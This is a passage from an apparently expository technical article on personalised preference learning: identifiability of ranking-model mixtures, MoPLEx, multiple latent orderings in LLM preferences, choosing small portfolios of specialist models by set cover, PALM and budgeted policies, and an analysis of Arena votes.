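In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six rankings is equally common in both populations, and collecting more data could not distinguish them. Yet the two specialist models built for Population 1 would be quite different from the two built for Population 2.

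The general proof also uses types of user who care about only one item. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that item's position, so m numbers describe each type completely. With 2k types and fewer than 2k numbers for each, some weighted combination of the types must cancel to zero. Zhao and colleagues find such a combination with k positive and k negative weights. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures that produce the same data.

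For two types, four items are enough to rule out such lookalikes. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2k items are enough for k types. They also point to an earlier Irish election study that fitted four types to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Ruling out lookalikes with four types requires at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the same ballots.

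#### Short rankings

Things get harder if each person ranks only some of the items. Li and colleagues give an example with four replies. In one population, half of the users rank them ABCD and half BADC. In the other, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Here is what each population produces when users rank only three:

| Replies ranked | ABCD and BADC | ABDC and BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC |
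| A, B, D | ABD, BAD | ABD, BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD, ADC | ADC, ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD, BDC | BDC, BCD |

The two columns match in every row, so they also match for every pair. The populations differ only in whether the people who put A above B are the same people who put C above D, and a ranking of three replies can't include both choices.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that if there are k types of people and each person ranks l items from a longer list, different mixtures of types can produce the same distribution of rankings whenever l ≤ 2k − 1. For two types, rankings of four items are enough to tell mixtures apart. So are lists of everyone's top three, or top-two lists combined with pairwise votes. Pairwise votes alone (l = 2) are not enough for two or more types.

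#### Why pairwise votes may still be enough

Failing the test means that *some* mixtures have lookalikes, but such mixtures may be rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two BT models is *generically* identifiable from pairwise votes on at least five items, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. Scores picked at random therefore have zero probability of producing one.

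Four items can't be enough, because they form only six pairs, so pooled votes give six percentages for seven unknowns. The unknowns are three free scores for each of the two types, plus the share of users in the first type. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, and Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove that there almost always is one.

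Zhao and colleagues have a similar result for full rankings. With m items, where m is at least six, mixtures of up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types are generically identifiable, meaning that the distribution of rankings determines the mixture in all but exceptional cases. This allows up to six types for eight items, though with five or six types there are exceptional cases where different mixtures produce the same distribution.

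These results are less reassuring for a provider than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues cover only two types and assume that the analyst knows every pair's exact win probability. With a finite number of votes, two mixtures with nearly equal win probabilities can be as hard to tell apart as two with identical ones. In the table's two populations, for example, each type might give the four replies scores of 11, 9, 1 and −1 in order of preference, and everyone might score a fifth reply at −10. The pairwise percentages would then differ slightly between the populations. In the first, A leads C by 10 for everyone and loses about 5 votes in 100,000. In the second, A leads C by 12 for half of the users and by 8 for the rest, and loses about 17 in 100,000. No other pair differs more between the populations.

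As in the earlier example with six LLMs, a second vote from the same person settles the question. If users follow their rankings strictly, one user who votes on both A against B and C against D is enough. Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier methods depend on such links between votes. One standard technique, tensor decomposition, needs at least three comparisons that the analyst knows come from the same type of user. Each comparison then gives separate evidence about the same hidden type, and the analyst can infer the types from the correlations between comparisons.

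The theorems also assume that each score can vary independently. A reward model computes its scores from text using the same weights for every prompt, so votes on one prompt constrain its scores on others. Li and colleagues say their analysis does not extend to these shared weights. A mixture of reward models may therefore succeed where a table of separate scores would fail.

### Making rankings longer with generated responses

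If rankings are too short to reveal the types, a provider could try to lengthen them, as Li and colleagues do in MoPLEx, published in August 2026. For each prompt, a base language model writes extra responses. MoPLEx places these below the responses that people ranked, without ordering them among themselves, and fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models by EM. To compute the chance that the top-ranked response comes first, the model divides that response's strength by the total strength of all the responses, including the extra ones.

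Li and colleagues argue that text from an untuned base model will usually be worse than the responses in a curated data set. They scored the generated responses with ranking models trained on each criterion in UltraFeedback, one of their test sets. More than 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two places. Ranking all of them below the existing responses would therefore misplace up to 19%.

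The identifiability proof also doesn't cover the procedure MoPLEx uses. It shows that the longer rankings make the types identifiable if there are at least k generated responses, all with different scores. But the proof assumes that people really rank the longer list, and it uses the frequency with which each type ranks a generated response *first*. MoPLEx has no data on this frequency, because it places the generated responses last no matter who ranked the others.

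#### A test with known types

To check that short rankings are a problem in practice, Li and colleagues built a data set in which each response is a list of k integers and users of type c rank the lists by their c-th integer. They trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on rankings of two to eight responses and measured how often it assigned new rankings to the right type. With three or four types, its accuracy on pairwise comparisons was close to random guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose as the rankings got longer.

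Some of this error is unavoidable when assigning a single comparison, because a vote on a pair can't separate two types that agree about it. Assuming the integers are independent, someone who knew all the types perfectly could still assign only 58% of pairwise votes correctly with three types and 47% with four, compared with 33% and 25% for random guessing. The model scored well below 58% and 47%, so it had failed to learn the types.

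#### UltraFeedback and PERSONA

Li and colleagues then used two more realistic data sets. In UltraFeedback, the four "types" are criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness) rather than people. Each prompt has four responses, and they kept only cases where the rankings differ between criteria. In PERSONA, the types are its twelve profiles, and the data contain only pairwise comparisons. In the table below, clustering accuracy is the share of rankings that a method assigns to the right type, and ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that it orders correctly.

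| | UltraFeedback, clustering | UltraFeedback, ranking | PERSONA, clustering | PERSONA, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | 63.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Best earlier mixture of BT models | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, the earlier mixtures barely beat the 25% that guessing would give, and they order responses less accurately than the best single model. A bad set of specialists can be worse than none. (The abstract gives 43.7% as MoPLEx's average improvement in clustering. That figure is its lead on UltraFeedback alone, in percentage points; the average over both data sets is 40.6.)

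Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes on UltraFeedback. Without the generated responses, ranking accuracy falls from 75.0% to 70.7%. With one Plackett–Luce model instead of four, it falls to 65.5%. Breaking the rankings into pairs lowers it to 71.6%, still 11 points ahead of the earlier BT mixtures, so longer rankings explain only part of MoPLEx's lead. On truthfulness, MoPLEx is less accurate than the best single model, at 70.5% against 74.5%.

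The PERSONA result needs a different explanation from the one in the paper. A pairwise vote has only two possible outcomes, so with twelve equally common profiles it can identify the right one at most two times in twelve (17%), unless the prompt or the responses also give clues. Generated responses give no information about the voter, because MoPLEx ranks them last for everyone. Most of the 57% accuracy must therefore come from differences between the prompts or responses that go with each profile. Such clues could be useful to a provider, but they aren't evidence that longer rankings reveal a user's taste.

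The ranking accuracies are probably too high as well. Li and colleagues choose a specialist for each test item using the fitted mixture's type probabilities, which depend on the ranking the specialist is supposed to predict. A provider wouldn't have that ranking for a new user. The benefit is also much smaller when the models write text. MoPLEx's policies beat the top-ranked response in the data set 58% of the time, as scored by reward models trained on each criterion, which is 4.3 points better than the earlier mixtures and 7 points better than single models.

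The extra models take little storage because each type adds only a small set of weights, called an adapter, to one shared base model. Four types increase the number of parameters by 13.5%, and twelve increase it by 40.5%. To save computing time, MoPLEx scores a few responses exactly and estimates the others by linear approximation, which lowers accuracy on UltraFeedback by 0.6 points.

### Choosing the number of types

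Chakraborty et al. and Li et al. both set the number of types in advance. A provider with real users doesn't know this number and can't find it from how well the model fits its training votes, because adding types never makes the best possible fit worse.

One way to choose the number of types is to try several and compare how well the resulting models predict votes kept out of the fitting. On PERSONA, MoPLEx's ranking accuracy is 65.2% with four types, 69.6% with eight, 76.4% with twelve and 76.7% with sixteen. Accuracy barely improves after twelve, which is the number of profiles the researchers put into the data. Real users may not fall into neat groups, and accuracy could then rise slowly as types are added, with no obvious place to stop.

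Another option is to let a prior distribution discourage unnecessary types. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) do this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a study of choices made mostly by LLMs. They asked seven open-weight LLMs to compare every pair of items within each of four fifty-item lists. The LLMs judged which joke was funnier, which US city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Human votes also exist for the last list, which comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

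#### Testing for a single noisy ordering

Before fitting any mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ordering plus random noise could explain each LLM's choices. The BT model and others like it satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if *i* beats *j* 60% of the time and *j* beats *k* 60% of the time, then *i* must beat *k* at least 60% of the time. If *i* beats *k* only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 5 points. Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all triples of items. They then fitted the rising curve that best predicts the probability that one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it to see how large a shortfall chance alone would produce.

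The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases and remained significant when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

A provider could run the same test on users' votes before building specialists. The test has two weaknesses: it only approximates the hidden scores, using average win rates, and ruling out one noisy ordering doesn't show that several orderings explain the data. For example, OLMo 3 7B's excess shortfall on half-lives, about 0.077, was one of the largest of any LLM on any list, but the mixture model found only one component for it. The mixture model found two for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes, where the excess was much smaller, about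 0.012.

#### Counting effective types

The mixture model has up to five components, each a BT model with an added chance of choosing at random. A Dirichlet-process prior favours putting most of the weight on a few of them. Components with very little weight hardly matter, so Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of components, the exponential of the entropy of the weights. This number is 2 for two equally weighted components and 1.4 for a 90/10 split.

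For the human Moral Machine votes, the effective number of components is 2.57, from three components with 59%, 26% and 15% of the weight. The largest favours saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second nearly reverses this, favouring doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal, and an aggregate ranking would have hidden it. The third is unrelated to the ranking of Gemma 4 31B, an LLM whose choices resemble the largest human component.

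But those are shares of comparisons, which may not match shares of people. The model draws a component separately for each comparison and uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. The same counts could come from three groups of people with fixed views or from individuals who waver between views. Portfolios would suit the first case much better than the second. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers only two components.

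To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out every comparison for a fifth of the item pairs and predicted them from the rest. Across the LLMs, the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single BT model in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The extra components therefore capture something real, but not necessarily a difference in values. On city populations, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components ranked Denver third and its main one ranked it 41st, while the correct rank was 19th. Hidden types in users' votes could likewise reflect a shared mistake. When an LLM votes in place of people, as GPT-4 did for Chakraborty and colleagues, some of the types could come from the LLM rather than from the people it stands in for.

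To test how far the count can be trusted, Chawla and colleagues generated votes from one, two, three or five known components and tried to recover them. With one component, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the typical error rose from 0.01 to 0.31. Most of the error was in the two smallest components, which a provider would need to build a specialist for a minority. Recovery also failed when there were many components with similar scores, or when most votes were random. Several of the study's own results fall in this difficult range. DeepSeek-R1 14B has an effective number of 4.89 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 on city populations. Both are close to the model's maximum of five, so the true number could be higher.

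## Choosing a small set of specialists

A provider with a pool of candidates has to decide which ones to keep. Checking every combination is usually impractical. For example, Moondra and colleagues have a pool of 389 rankings, which allows about 72 billion ways to pick five. Keeping the five with the highest individual coverage is quick, but all five may suit the same users.

Moondra and colleagues look for a *(λ, ν)-portfolio*, a set of models in which at least a share ν of users each have a model with an error of at most λ. In a (0.1, 0.99)-portfolio, for example, at least 99% of users have a model with an error of at most 0.1. In the Arena data, each vote counts as a separate user. A ranking covers a vote (has an error of at most λ on it) if its Bradley–Terry (BT) scores put the winner at least ln((1 − λ)/λ) ahead of the loser. This margin is 2.20 for λ = 0.1, 0.62 for λ = 0.35 and 0 for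 λ = 0.5.

The provider chooses λ and ν, then looks for the smallest portfolio that meets both. The definition doesn't protect particular groups, so with ν at 0.95, the 5% of users left uncovered could all speak the same language.

### A set cover problem

Once the provider has chosen λ, it needs to know only which users each candidate covers. The task is to find the fewest candidates that together cover a share ν of the users. This is the *partial set cover* problem, or *set cover* when ν is 1. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

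A simple *greedy* algorithm often does well. It starts with an empty portfolio and keeps adding the candidate that covers the most users still uncovered, until coverage reaches ν. Here is a case with six users where it goes wrong:

| Candidate | Users it covers |
|---|---|
| Left | 1, 2, 3 |
| Right | 4, 5, 6 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Six narrow candidates | one user each |

Middle covers four users, more than any other candidate, so the greedy algorithm picks it first. That leaves users 1 and 6. No candidate covers both, so the algorithm has to add two more, for a total of three. Left and Right alone would have covered all six users. Middle is rather like an aggregate model, since it suits the users in the centre and misses both ends. If the provider needed to cover only five of the six users, the greedy algorithm would need only two specialists, which is the minimum.

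Something similar seems to have happened with the Arena votes. At λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.95, the greedy portfolio has five rankings, including the global one. At the stricter threshold of λ = 0.45, it has only four and omits the global ranking. Those four also meet the looser threshold, so the portfolio of five was larger than necessary.

There is a limit to how far the greedy algorithm can overshoot. Suppose the smallest possible portfolio has k* members, and the algorithm still needs to cover r more users. The k* members together cover at least r of the users it has missed so far, so at least one of them covers r/k* or more. The algorithm's next pick must do at least as well. If the users that a pick newly covers share its cost equally, each of them therefore pays at most k*/r. Adding this up as r falls from νn to 1, where n is the number of users, gives a total of at most

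k* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(νn))

The sum in brackets grows roughly like the natural logarithm of νn. For 95% of the 89,193 decisive votes in the Arena data, the sum is about 11.9, so a greedy portfolio is guaranteed to be no more than almost twelve times the minimum size. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can have a much better guarantee for every possible pool.

### A fixed number of specialists

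A provider may instead be limited to k specialists, say five, and want to cover as many users as possible. It can run the same greedy algorithm and stop after k picks. Those k specialists always cover at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many users as the best k candidates would.

If the best k candidates cover M users and the algorithm has covered C so far, at least one of those k would add (M − C)/k users. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between C and M. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap is left, which is less than 1/e. With two specialists, at most a quarter is left. In the six-user example, the algorithm must then cover at least 4.5 users, which means at least five, and it covers five.

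Specialists bring diminishing returns. A new specialist adds only the users whom no other member of the portfolio covers, and that number never grows as the portfolio does. For example, Left adds three users to an empty portfolio, but only one to a portfolio that already contains Middle. The greedy algorithm's gains also never rise from one pick to the next. If a candidate added more users than the previous pick did, it would have added at least as many one step earlier, so the algorithm would have picked it then.

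Moondra and colleagues also tried portfolios on COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Their pool had 61 classifiers, one trained only for accuracy and sixty with fairness penalties of varying strength. At λ = 0.5, two classifiers covered 70% of defendants, but covering everyone took eight.

At λ = 0.4, coverage stopped at 83.6% because no classifier in the pool covered the remaining defendants. All of them had reoffended, and most were under 45 with few earlier offences. Better selection from the same pool can't help them, so the provider needs better candidates. A pool can also make coverage misleadingly high. For example, a classifier that always predicts reoffending and one that never does would together cover every defendant at any threshold, but the pair would be useless.

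### A guarantee that ignores the number of users

The greedy algorithm's guarantee gets weaker as the number of users grows, even if the new users have the same tastes as the old ones. A bound based on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* avoids this. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of users in which, for every subset, some candidate covers everyone in it and no one else in the group.

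For example, suppose users differ only in their preferred reply length, and each specialist covers everyone whose preference falls within some range. Given two users with different preferences, a range can include neither, either one or both. Given three, no range can include the shortest and longest preferences but leave out the one between them. The VC dimension is therefore 2, however many users there are.

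Brönnimann and Goodrich (1995), in *Almost optimal set covers in finite VC-dimension*, gave a fast method for finding a cover whose size is at most on the order of d · log(d · k*) times the minimum, k*, where d is a dimension of this kind. With d = 2 and k* = 5, that factor is 4.6 times an unspecified constant, regardless of the number of users.

The method gives each candidate a weight and picks a small set that covers every user whose suitable candidates hold a large enough share of the total weight. If the set misses someone, the method doubles the weight of every candidate that suits that user and picks a new set. The smallest portfolio that covers everyone always contains at least one of those candidates, so the portfolio's weight grows faster than the total, and the method eventually finds a set that covers every user. A later paper, *Hitting sets when the VC-dimension is small*, computes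 the weights by linear programming instead.

Moondra and colleagues use this result for their own guarantee, which applies only when ν is 1. They take d to be the VC dimension described above, but Brönnimann and Goodrich's theorem uses the *dual* VC dimension, which swaps the roles of users and candidates. The dual is the size of the largest group of candidates in which, for every subset, some user is suited by those candidates and no others in the group. It can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension, so the guarantee as stated doesn't follow in general. It does hold for linear models, their main application, because both dimensions then grow in proportion to the number of features.

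### Solving the problem exactly

When the pool and the number of users are small enough, the provider can look for the true minimum with an *integer program*. Let t_j be 1 if the provider keeps candidate j and 0 otherwise, and let u_i be 1 if user i counts as covered. Then

minimise the sum of all t_j, subject to

- the sum of all u_i is at least νn
- for each user i, u_i is at most the sum of t_j over the candidates that cover user i

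The second condition stops the program from counting a user whom no chosen candidate covers. For the six users, a solver would return Left and Right. The running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but solvers are often much faster.

For larger problems, the provider can let the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the program easy to solve but may produce fractions of specialists. If there are three users and each of three candidates covers a different pair, the smallest fractional solution is half of each candidate, for a total of 1.5. A real portfolio can't be smaller than that, so it needs at least two specialists. The provider then has to round the fractions to get a real portfolio, which may add members.

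Moondra and colleagues used this shortcut on the Arena votes. They write that the resulting portfolios match or beat the greedy ones, which is true of size at 10 of the 11 thresholds they list from 0.05 to 0.60. The rounded portfolio is smaller at four thresholds, the same size at six and larger at one (λ = 0.1, where it has seven rankings and the greedy portfolio has six). At λ = 0.4, the greedy portfolio had very small errors on many votes, but it had larger errors on the votes it served badly and a higher average error than the rounded portfolio.

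### When every candidate needs a training run

So far we have assumed that the provider knows what each candidate covers. This is realistic for rankings, where the computation is light enough that Moondra and colleagues did all of theirs on a MacBook. With policies, the provider has to train a candidate to find out how well it serves anyone, so it must first decide which candidates are worth training.

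Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose an algorithm for this called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs). They assume that all users care about the same d reward functions, such as helpfulness and brevity, and differ only in how they weigh them. A user is then a list of weights w_1, …, w_d that are at least zero and sum to 1. The value of a policy π to that user is

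J_w(π) = w_1 · R_1(π) + … + w_d · R_d(π) − f(π)

where R_i(π) is the policy's average score on reward i and f(π) is an optional penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let opt(w) be the highest value that any policy can reach for the weights w. Kim and colleagues want a portfolio in which, for *every* possible w, some policy has a value of at least

(1 − ε) · opt(w) − δ

Unlike a (λ, ν)-portfolio, PALM must cover every user, and its standard for each is that user's best policy rather than a fixed error. Because PALM takes the reward functions as given, it needs no votes, but it also can't represent two users who both value helpfulness and disagree about which reply is more helpful.

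A small portfolio can serve all of the infinitely many weightings because a policy's value changes gradually with the weights. Suppose moving from w to v changes the value of every policy by at most 0.02. Then, under v, the best policy for w is at most 0.04 below the best policy for v, because the move can lower the value of the first by up to 0.02 and raise the value of the second by up to 0.02.

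#### The grid

PALM starts by laying a grid over the possible weightings. An evenly spaced grid works poorly when a weight is close to zero. With steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point to a user with weights (0.95, 0.05) may be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Spacing the points by a constant percentage would fix this, but would require more and more points as a weight approaches zero.

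PALM therefore combines the two, using the values 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1. The steps are proportional except the first, from 0 to α. PALM sets one weight to 1, lets the others take any value on the list, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. With α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the list is 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. For two rewards this gives 13 weightings, in which the larger weight is 1, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.57 or 0.5.

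A list of g values gives g^d − (g − 1)^d weightings of d rewards. With 16 values, that is 31 weightings for two rewards, 721 for three, 14,911 for four and about 5 × 10²² for 19.

#### The lazy search

Training a policy for every grid point would give a good portfolio, but PALM is designed to avoid most of that training. For each point, it compares the best value that any existing policy achieves with an upper limit on what a new policy could achieve. If the two are close enough, it doesn't train a new one.

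The upper limit comes mainly from a geometric fact. Each policy's value is a straight-line function of the weights, and opt(w) is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph curves upward. Between two points where the provider knows opt(w), the true value can't lie above the straight line that joins them. (PALM can also use the fact that opt(w) can't change faster than the largest possible reward allows.)

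Here is an example with no drift penalty. Suppose the provider has trained a policy for users who care only about brevity and another for users who care only about thoroughness:

| Policy trained for weights | Brevity score | Thoroughness score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For a user with weights (0.5, 0.5), the brevity policy is worth 0.6 and the thoroughness policy 0.5. The upper limit is halfway between 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. A new policy could be much better, so PALM trains one for these weights. Suppose it scores 0.8 on brevity and 0.7 on thoroughness, which gives it a value of 0.75.

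For a user with weights of (0.75, 0.25), the new policy is worth 0.775, and the upper limit is halfway between 0.9 and 0.75, or 0.825. A policy trained for this user could therefore add at most 0.05, or 6% of the limit. This is within the 10% tolerance, so PALM skips the training run. The same is true for (0.25, 0.75), so three training runs are enough for these five weightings. At each step, PALM trains for the grid point with the largest possible shortfall beyond the tolerance.

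The limits assume that each training run finds the best policy for its weights, which real training doesn't do. Kim and colleagues define the optimum as the best their training procedure can achieve and add any remaining training error to the guarantee.

#### Pruning and the size of the portfolio

The search may train policies that later ones make unnecessary. PALM removes them by solving another set cover problem, this time choosing among the trained policies to cover the grid points. In the example, the policy trained for equal weights is 11% short of the best value for brevity-only users and 12.5% short for thoroughness-only users. With a pruning tolerance of 15%, this policy alone covers all five weightings. At 12% the portfolio needs two policies, and at 10% it needs all three.

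Kim and colleagues prove that the final portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

members, with ε at most 2μ and δ at most 3dα times the largest total reward, plus 2μ times the largest drift penalty. The exponent d − 1 makes this grow exponentially with the number of rewards. For μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 557 policies for two rewards, about 232,000 for three and 86 million for four. These figures come from counting grid points, and actual portfolios are far smaller.

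If each user cares about at most S of the d rewards, PALM can build a separate grid for each set of S rewards and then search and prune the grids together. For a fixed S, the size limit grows only polynomially with d.

#### Four experiments

Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks. RLVR-GSM consists of maths problems, with rewards for helpfulness and brevity, though brevity counts only if the answer is correct. Safety Alignment has rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Helpful Assistants adds humour. For HelpSteer, they used four of the 19 criteria that ArmoRM scores. They trained a separate policy for each weighting of the rewards on RLVR-GSM and HelpSteer. For the other two tasks, they mixed the outputs of existing single-objective models while generating text, so trying a new weighting required no training.

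The table compares PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. Its last three columns show the worst shortfall across a set of test weightings, relative to a policy made for each weighting.

| Task | Grid points | Policies tried | Final portfolio | PALM | Even spacing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety Alignment | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
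| Helpful Assistants | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

For HelpSteer, PALM needed 11 or 12 training runs instead of 14,911, a large saving over a baseline that nobody would choose. Kim and colleagues also tried five search settings before choosing one, and these trials took up to 42 policies in the first round. On RLVR-GSM, where the grid was small, the search avoided only 20% of the runs on average.

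PALM also had an advantage over the other portfolios. On RLVR-GSM it trained about ten policies and kept the best combination of three, while the evenly spaced portfolio came from only three training runs. The table therefore matches portfolios on the compute needed to run them but not on the compute needed to build them. A fairer test of PALM's grid gives an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning. In that test, PALM's grid still did better on RLVR-GSM with three policies (2.2% against 3.3%, using the same two random seeds) and on Helpful Assistants with five (0.02% against 4.1%). On Safety Alignment with four policies the two were equal, though the evenly spaced grid took 12 tries and PALM's took eight.

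With three or more rewards, the "even spacing" comparison also may not be evenly spaced. Kim and colleagues draw its weights at random from a regular grid, so the portfolio can miss a corner of the grid. On Helpful Assistants, its worst shortfall rises from 4.5% with four policies to 13.7% with five, which shows how much the result depends on the draw.

For some small portfolios, PALM's worst shortfall in absolute reward was larger than a baseline's. Even spacing did better with one policy on RLVR-GSM (0.040 against PALM's 0.046) and with two on Safety Alignment (0.029 against 0.053), though in the second case the relative shortfalls were practically equal. Random weights did better with three policies on HelpSteer (0.138 against 0.171). This may be partly because Kim and colleagues chose each final portfolio by its relative shortfall, not its absolute one. They also set the search and pruning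 tolerances without enforcing all the conditions of their theorem, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover every portfolio they report.

Spacing the weights evenly can waste a policy, because equal distances between weights don't guarantee equal differences in behaviour. In an example from Safety Alignment, policies were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with weights (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as the one with weights (0, 1), which was that it isn't wrong, but consider the ethics. PALM chose (0.70, 0.30) as its third weighting, and that policy answered that people generally consider it wrong.

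Kim and colleagues picked the four HelpSteer criteria (coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score) because their scores were only weakly correlated. They then tested the same portfolios on weightings of all 19 criteria, and the worst shortfall rose only moderately, from 17.6% to 20.6% with two policies and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three. However, half of the 100 test weightings gave weight only to the original four. The researchers had also excluded HelpSteer's verbosity and complexity scores before choosing the four, although length is one of the most obvious things users disagree about. In all four tasks, the policies were scored by reward functions, most of them learned models, so it is unclear whether real users would find the policies as close to their ideal as those scores suggest.

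### Improving the policies and the matches together

PALM trains each policy for one weighting and then leaves it unchanged. Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, start with a fixed number of policies, k, and keep adjusting each one to suit its users. Their motivating examples are medical devices and self-driving cars, where a regulator may have to approve every policy separately and approval can take years.

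Each of n users has their own reward function, and the aim is to maximise the users' total reward. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the policy that gives them the highest average reward.
2. Improve each policy for the combined rewards of the users assigned to it.

This method works like k-means, the standard clustering method, with policies in place of cluster centres. Park and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues cluster users by their votes in a similar way, but here the rewards are known and the method trains the policies directly. In a second version, each user has a probability of belonging to each policy, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities along with the policies.

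Neither step can lower the total reward, and there are only finitely many ways to assign users, so the alternation eventually stops. Ivanov and Ben-Porat prove that it stops at a local optimum if step 2 always finds the best policy for its users. In practice, they make only one small training update before reassigning everyone.

A local optimum can be much worse than the best solution. Suppose four users each want a different combination of reply length (0 or 4) and formality (0 or 1), and a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If two policies start at length 2, one with formality 0 and the other with formality 1, each user goes to the policy with their preferred formality. Length 2 is then the best compromise for both pairs, so nothing changes, and the total loss is 16. Splitting the users by length instead would reduce it to 1. As with expectation–maximisation, starting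 from several points makes a poor local optimum less likely.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat first tested the method on a five-by-five map with 25 users, each of whom wanted a character to collect something from a different square as quickly as possible. With a policy for every user, the best possible average reward is 93.6. The average was above 85 with three policies and above 90 with ten. Each policy covered a different area of the map by a short route.

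A common alternative is to train one policy for everyone, cluster users by the rewards they get from it, and then train a policy for each cluster. This did much worse here because the shared policy visited every square and gave all users the same reward, which left no differences to cluster by. A provider could have the same problem if it looks for hidden types of users in their reactions to a single, carefully balanced model.

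In the other tests, simulated robots had to move at the speeds that 100 or 1,000 users preferred. Both versions of the method beat random assignment for all four robots. They also generally beat the clustering method, except on a four-legged robot called Ant.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat's method can handle a thousand reward functions because it never builds a grid, whereas the grid in PALM, by Kim and colleagues, becomes unmanageable well before that. But Ivanov and Ben-Porat need to know users' reward functions in advance, for instance from surveys, and they acknowledge that the total reward can be high even when a few people get very low rewards. PALM has to serve every possible weighting, so it may use one of its few policies for a combination of priorities that no actual user has.

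## Five rankings against one on Arena votes

In May 2026, Moondra and colleagues reported that five Bradley–Terry (BT) rankings cover over 96% of a large set of Arena votes, while a single global ranking covers 21%. They concluded that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters", which, if true, would be a good reason for a provider to give up its aggregate model. But five random rankings can cover just as many votes, so the result is much weaker evidence about users than it looks.

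### The votes and the 389 rankings

The votes come from a public release that spans 17 April to 25 July 2025. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, count 135,634 votes on 53 LLMs, with about 30% of the prompts about programming. Moondra and colleagues left out the "both bad" votes and used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 LLMs and 116 languages. They counted a tie as half a win for each LLM.

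They fitted a global ranking to all of these votes. Then they grouped the votes by language, language family, task, language and task together, and family and task together. The "Dutch creativity" group, for example, contains votes on Dutch prompts that Arena labels as creative. A prompt can carry several of Arena's ten task labels, so the same vote can appear in many groups. They fitted a separate BT ranking to each group with at least 50 votes, which produced 388 rankings in addition to the global one.

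At λ = 0.35, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a 65% chance. Every vote counts as a separate user, even when one person cast several. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish disagreement between users from one user's inconsistency.

This table shows how many rankings the two selection methods needed to cover 95% of the decisive votes, and which groups the greedy algorithm picked:

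| λ | Greedy | Integer program (rounded) | Groups in the greedy portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 7 | Arabic creative writing, Thai domain knowledge, Arabic code, Hungarian creativity, Malay, Latin, Swedish domain knowledge |
| 0.20 | 6 | 6 | Arabic creative writing, Thai, Arabic code, Malay, Dutch complexity, Swedish domain knowledge |
| 0.35 | 5 | 5 | Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code, Romanian domain knowledge |
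| 0.45 | 4 | 4 | Persian creative writing, Portuguese creative writing, Romanian, Bengali complexity |
| 0.60 | 3 | 3 | English specificity, Vietnamese real-world tasks, Indonesian complexity |

One ranking is enough when λ is 0.70 or higher. The study's main comparison, 96% against 21%, appears to use λ = 0.35, the threshold marked on its coverage plot.

### What meaningless rankings can cover

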